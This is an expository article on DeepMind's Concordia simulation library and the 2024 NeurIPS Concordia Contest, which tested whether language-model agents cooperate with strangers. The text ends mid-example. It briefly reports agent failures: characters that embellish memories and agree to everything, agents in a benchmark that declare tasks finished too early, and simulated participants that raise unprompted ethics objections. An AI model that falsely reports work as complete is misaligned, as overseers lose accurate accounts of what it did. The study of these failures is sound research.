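# Concordia and the 2024 NeurIPS contest on cooperation between language-model agents

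## Why test whether AI agents can cooperate with strangers

Concordia is an open-source software library from Google DeepMind for running simulations in which language models play the characters. Each character, or agent, acts by describing in plain English what it is trying to do, and another language-model program, the game master, determines what happens. In autumn 2024, a group of researchers used the library for a public competition, the Concordia Contest, at NeurIPS, a large annual conference on machine learning. Entrants wrote agents, which the organisers put into situations such as haggling over a price or choosing a pub with friends, where an agent could do well only by cooperating with the other characters. The entrants did not know beforehand what the final situations would be or how the other characters would behave.

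The idea behind the contest is older than Concordia. It comes from research on how to measure cooperation among programs and why the best-known tests of machine skill don't measure it.

### Mixed motives

In a mixed-motive situation, the parties can gain by cooperating but also have conflicting interests. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from driving. A driver waiting for another car to leave a parking space is blocking the cars behind. The driver is willing to let them past, and would presumably prefer not to hold them up, but one of them might take the space. Unless the drivers behind can credibly promise not to take it, everyone has to wait.

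Chess and Go offer no such chance to cooperate, because whatever improves one player's prospects worsens the other's. Such games suited early research because, in a two-player game of pure conflict, there is a strategy that guarantees a certain minimum result on average against any opponent. The waiting driver also has a safe option, staying put, but it gives up the possible gain. Whether a riskier choice is worthwhile depends on who is driving the car behind.

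Purely cooperative tests leave out problems of trust and commitment, which, as Dafoe and colleagues point out, arise only where motives are mixed. In Hanabi, a card game in which all the players share one score, partners may misread each other's hints, but they never have a reason to lie or break their word.

They also argue that pure conflict is rare and that researchers had given it too much attention. If two players have two options each, and games are distinguished only by how each player ranks the four outcomes, there are 144 distinct games. In the overwhelming majority, the players have some interest in common. They believe pure conflict is rare in life too, but a count of abstract payoff tables can't settle that. Their citation evidence is more concrete but rough, because they sorted papers by keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma". Papers in machine learning and reinforcement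 learning gave around 10 to 15 per cent of their multi-agent citations to work on pure conflict, compared with 2 per cent for economics papers.

Five years later, the contest's organisers described a similar gap in tests of language-model agents in their report, *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025). Those tests typically used either a fixed set of partners or a fully competitive game.

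### Melting Pot

A program that has practised with the same partners for a long time may have just learned their habits, in which case a good score with them is poor evidence that it can cooperate with anyone else. People who build image classifiers guard against the same mistake by testing on pictures the program has never seen. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, applied that practice to groups of interacting agents. Building a new test world takes about as much work as building a computer game. But an agent's co-players are part of its world, so changing them creates a new test with much less work.

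Melting Pot is a set of small game worlds for agents that learn from scratch by reinforcement learning, using trial and error to pursue a numerical reward. The researchers split each test into two parts. One part is the substrate, which consists of the map, the objects and the rules, but not the inhabitants. In the substrate *Clean Up*, for instance, players earn reward by picking berries, but the berries stop growing if a nearby river gets too dirty, and cleaning it takes time away from picking. The agents under test, which the researchers call focal agents, could practise on the substrate as much as their designers liked, but only with one another. They saw a patch of coloured pixels and had to learn the rules by playing.

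For the test, the researchers added background players trained separately to have particular habits. One in *Clean Up*, for example, cleans the river only while others are cleaning. A substrate together with its background players makes a scenario, and the focal agents met each scenario zero-shot, with no chance to practise on it beforehand. In resident mode, the focal agents were the majority and had to keep cooperating with a few unfamiliar players among them. In visitor mode, they were the minority and had to learn the majority's ways. Leibo and colleagues illustrate the two modes with a self-driving car company, which cannot know whether its cars will be a few among human drivers or most of the traffic. The score was the average reward of the focal agents alone.

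The first suite had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios, and agents often scored well below their training results. Some agents, called "prosocial", had been trained to maximise the whole group's reward instead of their own. In a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is worthwhile only if others do too, two kinds of prosocial agent did about as well in training as their selfish counterparts. With unfamiliar players, their scores fell closer to those of an agent acting at random. They had trained only with other cooperators, and defectors took advantage of them. Yet in *Clean Up*, only the prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random. Leibo and colleagues concluded that a good agent would have to balance generosity and selfishness according to circumstances.

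Melting Pot became the basis of a public competition at NeurIPS in 2023. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a non-profit that supports research in this field, ran it with Google DeepMind and MIT, according to the foundation's *Melting Pot Contest 2023*. More than 600 people took part. *Melting Pot Contest*, by Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024), reports that entrants trained agents for four of the substrates and tested them on public scenarios, but were ranked only on scenarios that the organisers had held back. In those scenarios, the agents met new players in worlds they already knew.

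### Agents that use language

Leibo and colleagues noted in 2021 that communication and language made up the largest area of existing research that their suite did not cover. An agent in *Clean Up*, for example, can walk, turn and pick berries, but it cannot use language to promise to clean the river tomorrow or to complain that another agent never does.

A language model by itself receives text and returns more text, without keeping a record of the exchange. A language-model agent therefore combines a model with a scaffold, the code that manages the model's memory, prompts and reasoning steps. Smith and colleagues write this combination as LLM(*f*(*o*)), where *o* is what the agent observes, *f* is the scaffold, which turns the observation into a prompt, and LLM is the model, whose reply becomes the agent's action. The scaffold can also store what happened an hour ago, do arithmetic, enforce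 a rule that the agent must follow, or call the model several times before the agent acts.

How much a scaffold can add became clear in 2023, when Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, put 25 characters into a simulated small town and ran them on a version of ChatGPT for two days of game time. Each character began as a paragraph of description. From then on the scaffold wrote everything the character perceived or did into a long list in plain English, the memory stream. The list soon grew too long to show to the model in full, so the scaffold chose what to include by giving each memory a score:

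score = recency + importance + relevance

A memory's recency score falls with every game hour since the scaffold last retrieved it. The model rates the event's importance from 1 (brushing one's teeth) to 10 (a break-up). Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation. The scaffold rescales all three scores to between 0 and 1, weights them equally, and puts the memories with the highest combined scores into the prompt.

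The scaffold used the same list for reflection and planning. A few times a day it prompted the model to draw general conclusions from recent memories, for example that a student was devoted to his research, and stored these "reflections" alongside the raw events. It also had the model draft a plan for each day and break it into pieces of 5 to 15 minutes. The plan could change when something unexpected came up.

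In the best-known episode, the researchers gave one character, Isabella, the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party and left the rest to the simulation. Twelve other characters heard about the party through ordinary conversation, and five came to the right café at the right time. Of the seven who didn't come, three said in interviews that they had other commitments, while four expressed interest but had never planned to go. This is a fair amount of coordination for characters whose lines all came from a model that retains nothing between exchanges, though the result comes from one run of one simulated town.

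Park and colleagues tested the scaffold more strictly by switching parts of it off. They interviewed the characters, asked 100 people to rank the answers by believability, and converted the rankings into ratings on a scale similar to the one used for chess players. The full scaffold scored 29.9. The rating fell to 26.9 without reflections, 25.6 without reflections or plans, and 21.2 with no access to the memory stream at all. Crowdworkers who answered in the characters' place scored 23.0, though the researchers did not present them as the best humans can do. All four versions of the scaffold used the same model, so the differences between their ratings come from the scaffold.

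The characters also had faults. They missed memories they needed and sometimes embellished the ones they found. One described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *Wealth of Nations*. The characters were too agreeable as well. Isabella rarely turned down suggestions for her party, even ones that had nothing to do with her interests, such as a professional networking event. The researchers suspected that this came from the training that makes chat models polite and helpful. Being too agreeable does little harm in a town where everyone means well, but it resembles the weakness of the Melting Pot agents that had only ever met cooperators. The 100 people judged believability rather than success, and a believable character can still get a terrible deal.

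### Concordia and the contest

Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind and Google Research, introduced Concordia in December 2023 in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*. They built it mainly to simulate people, so that social scientists could run experiments on artificial populations and companies could test apps on simulated users. Their examples include a small-town election and a dispute over damaged property. They handled memory as Park and colleagues had, but made the rest of the scaffold easier to take apart and rearrange. The idea of a game master comes from tabletop role-playing games such as Dungeons & Dragons, where one player tells the story and decides the results of what the others attempt.

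Five of the ten people behind Concordia had also worked on Melting Pot, and the same five helped organise the 2024 contest. The Cooperative AI Foundation ran it with colleagues from Google DeepMind, MIT, UC Berkeley and UCL. In the NeurIPS listing, *The Concordia Contest*, the organisers presented it as a successor to the 2023 competition. They said they had moved to language because they expected people to make growing use of personalised language-model agents, which would have to deal with many other parties, both human and machine. They thought it would soon matter a great deal whether such agents could cooperate with those parties.

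Dafoe and colleagues warn that skill at cooperation can help a group shut others out, and that some of the abilities involved are close to those needed for coercion. For example, a party that can make a credible promise can usually make a credible threat. Trivedi and colleagues accepted this point for the 2023 contest and said they wanted to advance abilities that help cooperation more than they help anything else, as far as the two can be separated. The concern is about how people use capable agents, so it isn't a reason to leave the ability unmeasured, and if anything it makes measurement more useful.

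The Cooperative AI Foundation's March 2025 retrospective, *Concordia Contest*, gives the organisers' two aims. The main one was to build a community of researchers interested in cooperation among language models. The second was to collect agents that cooperate in complex situations and use them for a technical report on which designs cooperate better. Much of the money on offer served the first aim. The foundation's call for entries, *Concordia Contest 2024*, lists $10,000 in prizes, alongside $10,000 in travel grants and $50,000 in computing credits for people from groups with few resources or little presence in the field. In September, the foundation and the research organisation Apart Research ran a weekend hackathon that let newcomers try the software first.

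Entrants had to write a single agent that could play a person in many different situations. The announcement from MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM), *The Concordia Contest at NeurIPS 2024* (2024), refers to cooperation in groups "that also contain strangers". The contest tested whether anyone could build a language-model agent that cooperates well with strangers in situations that neither the agent nor its designer has seen before.

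## How a Concordia simulation works

A Concordia simulation runs as a loop. The game master tells an agent what it perceives, the agent responds, and the game master works out the result. Agents can only attempt actions, so if a character announces that he is buying a house, the game master can rule that he doesn't have the money.

On each step, according to Vezhnevets and colleagues, the game master must determine the state of the world, what event results from the player's attempted action, what each player perceives of that event, and how the event changes the grounded variables. Grounded variables are quantities the simulation must track reliably, such as money, votes or stock on a shelf. The experimenter chooses them for each simulation, and ordinary Python code maintains their values.

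### One haggling exchange

The exchange below is an invented example. Nadia wants a second-hand bicycle that her neighbour Tom is selling for £90, and she has £70. The simulation tracks the time, who owns the bicycle and how much money each has. Nadia goes first.

| Stage | Text or values at this stage |
|---|---|
| 1. The game master sends Nadia an observation | "It is 10:00. Nadia is at Tom's stall. Tom is asking £90 for the bicycle. Nadia has £70." |
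| 2. Nadia's components search her memory | "Nadia saw a similar bicycle for £65 last week." "Tom once mended Nadia's gate and wouldn't take any money." |
| 3. The components prompt the model with intermediate questions and keep its answers | "Nadia is bargaining with a neighbour she will see again." "Nadia is careful with money but hates to offend people." |
| 4. The model writes an attempted action | "Nadia mentions the similar bicycle at £65 and offers Tom £60." |
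| 5. The game master decides what happened | "Nadia offers Tom £60 for the bicycle and waits for his answer." |
| 6. Code updates the grounded variables | Nadia £70; Tom £20; owner of bicycle: Tom; time 10:05 |
| 7. The game master tells each player what it perceives | To Tom: "Nadia has offered £60 for the bicycle." To a player across town: nothing |

Tom then takes his turn in the same way. Suppose he tries to accept. The game master writes that the sale went through. The code moves £60 from Nadia to Tom, leaving her with £10 and him with £80, and records her as the owner. If they had agreed on £75, the code could have blocked the sale because Nadia had only £70, and the game master would have told her that the action was invalid.

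The game master goes through the players in a random order and moves the clock forward either after each turn or once everyone has acted. It can also hand part of the action to a second, temporary game master with a faster clock. The example simulations released with the library handle conversations this way, so that a main game master whose clock moves in hours doesn't have to deal with individual remarks.

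Vezhnevets and colleagues write the loop as a series of draws from a language model. Below, p( · | x) stands for the probabilities that the model gives to possible continuations of a text x, and the sign ~ means that the program picks one continuation at random according to those probabilities:

- new text of a component ~ p( · | memories, current components)
- action ~ p( · | the agent's components)
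- event ~ p( · | the game master's components, the action)
- observation ~ p( · | the game master's updated components)

The first line applies to the game master as well as to the agents, because the game master also has its own memory and components. Its components describe the world, while an agent's components describe the agent and its circumstances. Because of the third line, the same offer made in the same situation can lead to different events in two runs of the simulation.

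### Memory and components

Concordia keeps an agent's memories in the same kind of list that Park and colleagues used. To make the list searchable by meaning, a program computes an embedding for each sentence, which is a long series of numbers. Sentences with similar meanings get similar embeddings. When a component needs to know what Nadia thinks a fair price would be, the program computes an embedding for that question too and looks for the memories with the most similar embeddings. The search can find the sentence about the £65 bicycle even though that sentence doesn't contain the words "fair price". This is why the memory is called associative. If the search misses a memory, the agent acts as if the event had never happened.

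Before the simulation starts, the experimenter supplies some facts and traits for each character, such as an age and "slightly irritable", and the model writes a backstory and then a set of formative memories from different ages. In 2023 the researchers had not yet tested whether the characters showed their intended traits.

Components link this long memory to the short prompt that produces an action. Each maintains a piece of text about one aspect of the agent, such as its current plan or how it feels about its job. Some components use the model to summarise memories, while others are ordinary programs. A hunger component, for example, can add up the calories a character has eaten and check the time since the last meal. In the simplest design, the agent joins these texts end to end and adds a question such as "What would Nadia do next?"

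Because every intermediate text is in English, a person can read the record afterwards. To trace a bad decision, Vezhnevets and colleagues suggest checking whether the action was reasonable given the text the components supplied. If it wasn't, the fault lies with the model. Otherwise, the designer can go through the components to find which one supplied the misleading text. The researchers admit that this narrows a fault down to a particular call to the model but doesn't explain what happened inside the model during that call.

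### Acting appropriately and maximising reward

The library's designers took their picture of decision-making from James March and Johan Olsen, two political scientists, who proposed that people generally act as though they were answering three questions:

1. What sort of situation am I in?
2. Who am I, and what am I like?
3. How would someone like me behave here?

In stage 3 of the haggling example, Nadia's components answer the first two questions, and her action in stage 4 answers the third. One of the original example simulations, about four friends snowed in at a pub, gave its agents components for only these questions. The designers bet that a language model trained on an enormous amount of human writing could give reasonably realistic answers once it had enough information about the character.

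March and Olsen called this way of deciding the logic of appropriateness and contrasted it with the logic of consequence, in which an agent compares the results of its options. Suppose the bicycle is worth £80 to Nadia, and she thinks Tom would accept £50 with probability 0.3, £60 with probability 0.6 and £70 with probability 0.8. Her expected gains are 0.3 × £30 = £9, 0.6 × £20 = £12 and 0.8 × £10 = £8. An agent that maximises its expected gain offers £60. Given the same probabilities, it would offer a stranger the same amount, unless the calculation also included a monetary value for the friendship.

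A Concordia agent might also offer £60, but because that is what a careful, friendly buyer would do at a neighbour's stall. If her memory described Tom as a dealer from another town, her offer might change even if the numbers stayed the same. Vezhnevets and colleagues write that "there is no utility function under the hood" of such agents. They see this as an advantage for social science, because a game theorist has to specify the payoffs for every combination of choices in advance, and in many real situations nobody knows them.

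They qualify this contrast by noting that an agent can behave as if it were pursuing a goal when prompted to, and that a designer could add a component that runs a conventional reward-maximising algorithm. The contrast also applies better to the scaffold than to the model inside it. Developers usually train chat models further to produce answers that people rate highly, so the model has already been through a good deal of optimisation before the simulation starts.

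In the contest, Smith and colleagues wanted to measure how well an agent of this kind finds and uses opportunities for mutual gain, and they scored it on the outcomes. An entrant could therefore build a convincing character and still score badly.

### Version 2

In July 2025, after the contest, *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) described a redesigned version of the library. The redesign adopted the entity-component pattern from video-game programming. An entity is little more than a named container for components, which determine what it can do. To make a swimming goblin, a game designer adds a swimming component to a goblin instead of writing a new kind of creature. In Concordia, the players and the game master are entities, and so is a company or a court if the simulation needs one.

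A separate program, the engine, runs the simulation through two calls, "observe" and "act". When the engine calls "act", an entity's context components each contribute some text. A single acting component combines these contributions and returns one action, and the context components can then update themselves based on that action. A researcher can therefore change how an agent decides without changing its memory or personality. The engine also sets the order of play. Players can take turns, as in a conversation; all act at once, as when traders submit orders to a market; or act at any time, as on social media.

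The redesign separates the work of engineers, who write and test components, from that of designers, who assemble them into characters and scenarios, often starting from a ready-made set called a prefab. A designer should be able to see how a character would behave with a poorer memory and a stronger sense of obligation by changing settings.

The 2025 paper sorts users of such a tool into three groups by what they want from it, adapting the groups from Ron Edwards's 2004 essay on tabletop role-playing games. An Evaluationist wants to compare AI systems fairly, a Dramatist wants a good story, and a Simulationist wants a faithful model of some real process. These aims can conflict within a single scene. A Dramatist might have the game master bring in a rival buyer just as Tom is about to accept Nadia's offer. An Evaluationist comparing two buyers would find the test spoiled if the rival turned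 up for only one of them, and a Simulationist would want rivals to appear about as often as they do in real markets. Vezhnevets and colleagues argue that one library can serve all three groups but that each scenario has to put one aim first. They class the contest as Evaluationist.

### A language model as the world

A conventional computer game can respond only to actions its programmers foresaw. If Nadia offers to paint Tom's fence in part payment, a language-model game master can rule on the offer even though nobody wrote code about fences. This flexibility is its main attraction, but it also causes problems, because whatever the game master writes becomes fact for everyone in the simulation.

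It might write that Tom shook his head and came down to £80. The model would have made a decision that belonged to Tom's agent, and the new price would go into the game master's memory, so later prompts would present it as established. Rulings can also be inconsistent. The game master might count the fence as payment in one run and reject it in the next. This hardly matters in a story, but in a test it gives one agent an advantage unrelated to skill.

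Prompt wording is another source of error. Vezhnevets and colleagues wrote in 2023 that language models are often quite sensitive to the exact phrasing of a prompt. They advised researchers to check that results hold up when the phrasing and incidental details are varied, but added that such checks cannot replace a test on new cases.

The original library already had some remedies. A designer can limit an agent's answer to a number or to a choice from a list, so that Nadia has to name a price and Tom has to accept or refuse. Code can read such answers directly, without a model interpreting them. The designer can also have code run part of the world. When a character uses a simulated phone, the program translates the character's plain English into an app function, such as adding a meeting to a calendar, and the app's code carries it out. Both remedies reduce the agents' freedom. For example,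 an agent that can only answer "accept" or "refuse" can't bring up the fence.

### Choices from a list

An agent's answer is easy to read when it picks from a fixed list, but it may not be sensible. Lombardi and Lenci (2025), in *Doing Things with Words*, used Concordia to test whether agents take account of what other characters know. They built 200 simulations, each with two characters and a closing remark that the listener could take literally or as a hint. The listener chose from four possible actions. In one simulation, the speaker asks, "Can you open the window?", and the window's handle is broken. If only the listener knows about the handle, the sensible response is to explain that the window won't open. If only the speaker knows, the listener should try to open it.

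The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model released in 2024, although the paper's abstract calls it GPT-4. They often chose wrongly in all five versions of the task. In two versions, the researchers had added what the other character knew to the characters' memories, but this made no clear difference.

Lombardi and Lenci also examined the game master, which wrote an event statement after each action and then worked out how the event affected each character. They had the same model rate, from 1 to 5, how well these effects fitted the original scene, and the highest average rating was 2.11. They traced some of the problem to the event statement, which is a summary and can omit important details. In one case, the game master's prompt contained a character's belief involving his sister, but the event statement left it out, and the effects that followed no longer made sense. A milder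 version of this happens in stage 5 of the haggling table, where the event statement leaves out Nadia's remark about the £65 bicycle, so Tom decides without having heard her best argument.

The rating of 2.11 is weak evidence by itself, because GPT-4o-mini rated its own output. Two human annotators checked the ratings, and Lombardi and Lenci acknowledge the risk of circularity. The study used only one model and Concordia's existing components, so it can't separate the model's faults from those of the components. The lost information is more significant, because any game master that passes on summaries of events can make the same mistake, however good its model is.

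### Scripted scenes

A designer can also limit what the game master invents by writing the important events in advance and inserting them into the agents' memories. Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, did this to re-create three classic psychology experiments with Gemma 2 9B, the small Google model that the contest had used. They built one agent for each of three theories about why people change their minds:

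- **Festinger:** people change their minds to relieve the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts.
- **Aronson:** this happens only when the conflict threatens their view of themselves as decent or competent.
- **Bem:** people work out their attitudes by observing their own behaviour. The researchers implemented this theory with March and Olsen's three questions.

A fourth, "minimal" agent had no such reasoning steps.

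In the first experiment, participants rated some household goods, chose one of two to keep, and then rated them again. The choice was hard if they had rated the two items about equally. In the second, they spent a long time turning pegs on a board and were then paid a small or a large amount to tell the next participant that the task had been enjoyable. In the third, the experimenter told them that they would have to eat an earthworm, left them to wait, and then unexpectedly gave them the option of measuring it instead. A comparison group knew from the start that they could choose. The researchers ran each condition 50 times.

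| Result | Original study | Festinger agent | Aronson agent | Bem agent | Minimal agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in rating of chosen item, hard choice | 0.86 | 1.18 | 1.55 | 1.45 | 0.20 |
| Rise in rating of chosen item, easy choice | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.29 | −0.5 | 0.02 |
| Enjoyment of the peg task (−5 to +5), small payment | 1.35 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 1.15 |
| Enjoyment of the peg task, large payment | −0.05 | 0.09 | 0.39 | −0.02 | 1.33 |
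| Ate the worm, first told they had to | 80% | 60% | 78% | 86% | 0% |
| Ate the worm, free to choose throughout | 0% | 22% | 20% | 8% | 0% |

The agents built on the theories moved in the same direction as the human participants in all three experiments. For example, they rated the peg task higher after the small payment. The minimal agent did not follow the human pattern.

The match is less impressive because Matyas and colleagues kept adjusting the agents and the scenes until the known results appeared. With some adjustments, they came close to telling the agent the result. The Festinger agent's prompt included the claim that people usually rationalise what they have done instead of reversing it. In the peg experiment, the script gave the agent the opinion that $5 was a very small amount and a memory of having agreed to praise the task for that sum, so the agent never had a chance to refuse.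 The table therefore shows that a small model can act out these theories in a carefully set scene, but it does not come close to confirming them. The comparison with the minimal agent is more useful because it suggests that the added reasoning steps, and not just the scripted events, produced the changes.

Before the adjustments, agents offered a choice between a smart speaker and a wooden spoon often took the spoon, citing surveillance or criticising capitalism. Some treated turning pegs as meditation and enjoyed it. In the worm experiment, agents objected on grounds of animal welfare or research ethics, and one brought up the rules of ethics review boards. The researchers traced part of the problem to the library where every character started the day. They had meant it as a neutral detail, but together with signing up for a study, it had nudged the agents into acting like academics.

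To get stable results, the researchers defined "desirability" as net usefulness and gave the agents memories that the pegs were tedious and that they had no ethical concerns about the product study. They regard this tuning as part of the method because it reveals assumptions that the original experimenters never wrote down. They also say that systematic checks with different phrasing still have to be done, so it isn't clear how much the wording could change before the results did. People who write tests for agents face the same problem, since an agent can do badly because a harmless-looking phrase, like the library, led the model to treat the scene as something else.

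### State kept by code

Incognita, a framework built on Concordia, goes furthest in taking control of the world's state away from the language model. Agents still talk to one another in English, but a deterministic program (one that always gives the same result for the same input) carries out every action that changes that state. *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (Hsu and Lu, 2026) uses Incognita to study agents that have to get things done through others.

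The experiment used 18 customer-service tasks from an existing benchmark about an online shop and ran each task under three arrangements. In the first, the agent under test could look up and change orders itself. In the second, it had to ask a single assistant, played by a language model, who could do everything. In the third, those powers were divided among six specialists, and the agent had to find out who could do what. Specialists refused requests they couldn't handle and never suggested anyone else. The customer was also a language model, and a gate released the customer's details one at a time, only when the agent asked for them.

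To act, a specialist proposes an operation, such as changing an order. The program checks that the specialist is allowed to perform it and that the details are valid, then changes the database. Nobody can undo the change. At the end, another program compares the database with the correct final version, so a character can't make a refund happen just by saying that it happened. For seven of the tasks, a language model also judged some statements in English, and in ten trials this judge failed an agent whose database was correct.

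Hsu and Lu ran 864 trials in August 2026 with four OpenAI models, from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol. A quarter of the trials used the original benchmark's software as a reference point. All four models succeeded less often with six specialists than with one assistant, but with only 18 tasks, the difference for two of them could be due to chance. GPT-5.6 Sol did best with the specialists, succeeding 65 per cent of the time, compared with about 76 per cent with the single assistant. The results with specialists distinguished five of the six possible pairs of models, while the results from the two easier arrangements distinguished none. Hsu and Lu call that comparison exploratory.

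These success rates are much higher than those in the study's first version, *Evaluating Generative Agents with Actions Grounded in Socially Distributed Task Environments using Incognita* (July 2026), which reports 540 trials with three models. The models succeeded in 0, 8.9 and 17.2 per cent of trials. The weakest model declared the task finished too early in every trial, and the strongest did so in 58 per cent. The experiment changed between the two versions, so the difference in success rates doesn't measure how much models improved over the summer.

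Keeping the state in code makes it clear what happened to an order, but not whether the conversation about it was fair. With the six specialists, the models' most common difficulty was getting the information they needed. Out of 54 trials for each model, the number that failed in this way fell from 37 to 10 across the range of models. Hsu and Lu can't tell how many of these failures came from a badly worded request and how many from a simulated specialist's wrong answer. After the first batch of trials, they also found that the instructions for the simulated customer misrepresented the original task in 8 of the 18 cases, so they corrected the instructions and reran 384 trials.

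## What the contest meant by cooperative intelligence

The contest's definition of cooperative intelligence starts from an older definition of intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted a definition that would apply equally to people, animals and machines. They based it on what psychologists' definitions had in common: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." By this definition, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue has very low intelligence, because it played chess extremely well but would have been useless if someone had changed the rules.

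An agent can't pursue a goal unless it has some way of finding out what the goal is. A tester can explain a task to a person but not to a dog, and Legg and Hutter didn't want to assume that a machine would understand an explanation either. They therefore made the goal part of the environment. On each step, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as possible. Its intelligence is

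Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

where π is the agent, μ is an environment and V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there, which may not exceed 1. The sum covers every such environment that a computer program can describe. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that does so. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. No program can compute K exactly, so a real test can only approximate the formula.

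### Adding other agents

In this scheme, any other agents are part of the environment. But Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2014) pointed out in *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests* that an environment generated at random would almost never contain social behaviour. They deliberately put other agents into the test and measured how well an agent performs while interacting with them. Hernández-Orallo later co-authored the contest report.

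The result of such a test depends heavily on which other agents the tester chooses. Lions, for example, are good at predicting how zebras move but may be worse at hunting other animals. The choice is also partly circular, because a tester who wants a socially demanding test must already know how socially intelligent those agents are. For Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo, an agent that is open and generous but achieves little is sociable but not socially intelligent.

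Smith and colleagues extended Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence. A cooperatively intelligent agent must achieve its goals in a wide range of environments and with a wide range of co-players. They then narrowed the definition to goals that represent mutual gains. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo had defined cooperative social intelligence only for agents that share the same rewards, as Hanabi players do, but the contest needed a definition that also covered agents with conflicting interests.

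The Cooperative AI Foundation's call for entries worded the definition differently: an agent is cooperatively intelligent if it can reach its own goals "in ways that also promote social welfare", across many kinds of situation and partner. The two definitions agree on an ordinary sale. Suppose Tom's bicycle is worth £80 to Nadia and £50 to Tom. Any price in between leaves both better off, so the sale is a mutual gain and promotes social welfare. Under either definition, no price in that range is better than another. At £55 Nadia gains £25 and Tom £5, and at £65 they gain £15 each, but the total is £30 either way.

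A deal that affects someone outside it can meet one definition but not another. If Tom and the only other bicycle seller in town agree to charge at least £75, Tom has found a mutual gain with his co-player, but buyers pay more or go without. He has hardly promoted social welfare if the buyers' welfare counts. The call for entries doesn't specify whose welfare counts or how to add it up.

Dafoe and colleagues had already separated the two concerns behind these wordings. From the individual perspective, a researcher tries to help one agent achieve its goals among other agents. From the planner perspective, the researcher tries to improve some measure of the whole population's welfare, usually by changing rules or institutions. The contest report starts from the individual perspective, and the foundation's wording adds a condition from the planner perspective.

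The Cooperative AI Foundation writes on its main website that defining the skills behind cooperative intelligence will take further research. *4 Cooperative Agents*, a page from the foundation's online course, calls a formal definition "tricky" and gives a practical reason for keeping the agent's own goals in it. Most people and companies would probably choose an assistant that gets good deals for them over one that always puts the common good first, and a public-spirited agent that nobody uses won't improve cooperation.

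### Substrates, scenarios and scores

Smith and colleagues describe a substrate as a partially observable stochastic game without rewards, and write it as

E = ⟨S, O, A, p⟩

S is the set of possible states of the world, such as who owns the bicycle and how much money Nadia and Tom have. O contains what the players can observe, and A contains what they can do. The function p takes the current state and everyone's actions and gives the probability of each possible next state and set of observations. The game is stochastic because p gives probabilities, and partially observable because players receive observations rather than the full state. In a Concordia simulation, the game master fills the role of p.

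None of the four parts specifies how good an outcome is for anyone, so two researchers could agree on every detail of a Concordia substrate and still disagree about which player did best. In Legg and Hutter's scheme, by contrast, a complete description of the environment includes the rewards and therefore fixes the goal.

An agent's strategy, or policy, π gives the probabilities of its possible next actions after any history of observations and actions. The organisers pair a substrate with a background strategy ρ (the Greek letter rho) for the other players. They also choose a mode *m*, which is either resident or visitor. Together these make a scenario:

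G = ⟨E, ρ, *m*⟩

A focal agent π receives a single score, s(G, π), in each scenario G. Unlike Legg and Hutter's measure, the protocol does not weight scenarios by complexity, so the organisers' choice of scenarios determines which situations count most.

### Resident and visitor modes

The two modes come from Melting Pot, but Smith and colleagues tie them to three properties they want cooperation to have. A cooperatively intelligent agent should follow patterns of cooperation that resist the emergence of non-cooperative strategies, remain stable whenever possible, and change only into better ones.

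In resident mode, copies of the focal agent are the majority. A scenario with non-cooperative background players tests resistance, which is whether the copies keep cooperating despite those players. A scenario with cooperative background players tests stability, which is whether the copies keep cooperating when nobody gives them a reason to stop. In visitor mode, a scenario with a cooperative majority tests whether the focal agent can recognise how these players cooperate and adapt, even if its own way of cooperating is different.

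The inspiration was evolutionary game theory, which studies whether a few individuals with a new strategy can spread through an established population. In evolution, a strategy spreads if it does better than the strategies around it, but agents in a Concordia scenario don't reproduce. Resident mode therefore measures whether cooperation lasts through the simulation, which it can even if the newcomers end up richer than everyone else.

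The visitor test is also an imprecise measure of its intended property. Adapting to the majority is an improvement only if the majority's way is better or if matching the others is itself useful, as when drivers choose which side of the road to use. An agent could pass the test by conforming to a cooperative but wasteful custom.

### The cooperation-eliciting claim

These scores can measure cooperative intelligence only if cooperation is what earns a good score. Smith and colleagues therefore use scenarios they call cooperation-eliciting, in which a focal agent performs well "if (and only if)" it takes advantage of opportunities for mutual gain whenever they arise. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

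1. The designers can sort the players' strategies into cooperative and non-cooperative ones.
2. The substrate allows a variety of both.
3. Among the chosen background players, an agent that uses the opportunities for mutual gain does well.
4. Among the same players, an agent that fails to use them does badly.
5. A good score therefore shows that the agent can find and use such opportunities.

The sorting drew on the work of the economist Thomas Schelling, who reduced complex situations with many players to choices between two options. The background strategies follow familiar human patterns, such as naive altruism, stubbornness, and cooperating only if others do. The agent has to work out for itself what counts as cooperation in each new situation.

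A strike is a good test of the argument because each worker has an obvious choice between two options. This example is invented and simpler than the contest's own labour scenario. Five workers want higher pay, and the strike succeeds if at least four join. On the first day, a worker earns 2 by working and 0 by striking. Everyone works for the next three days, earning 4 a day if the strike succeeded and 2 a day if it failed.

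| Number of other workers who strike | Total pay for striking | Total pay for working |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | 0 + 3 × 2 = 6 | 2 + 3 × 2 = 8 |
| 3 | 0 + 3 × 4 = 12 | 2 + 3 × 2 = 8 |
| 4 | 0 + 3 × 4 = 12 | 2 + 3 × 4 = 14 |

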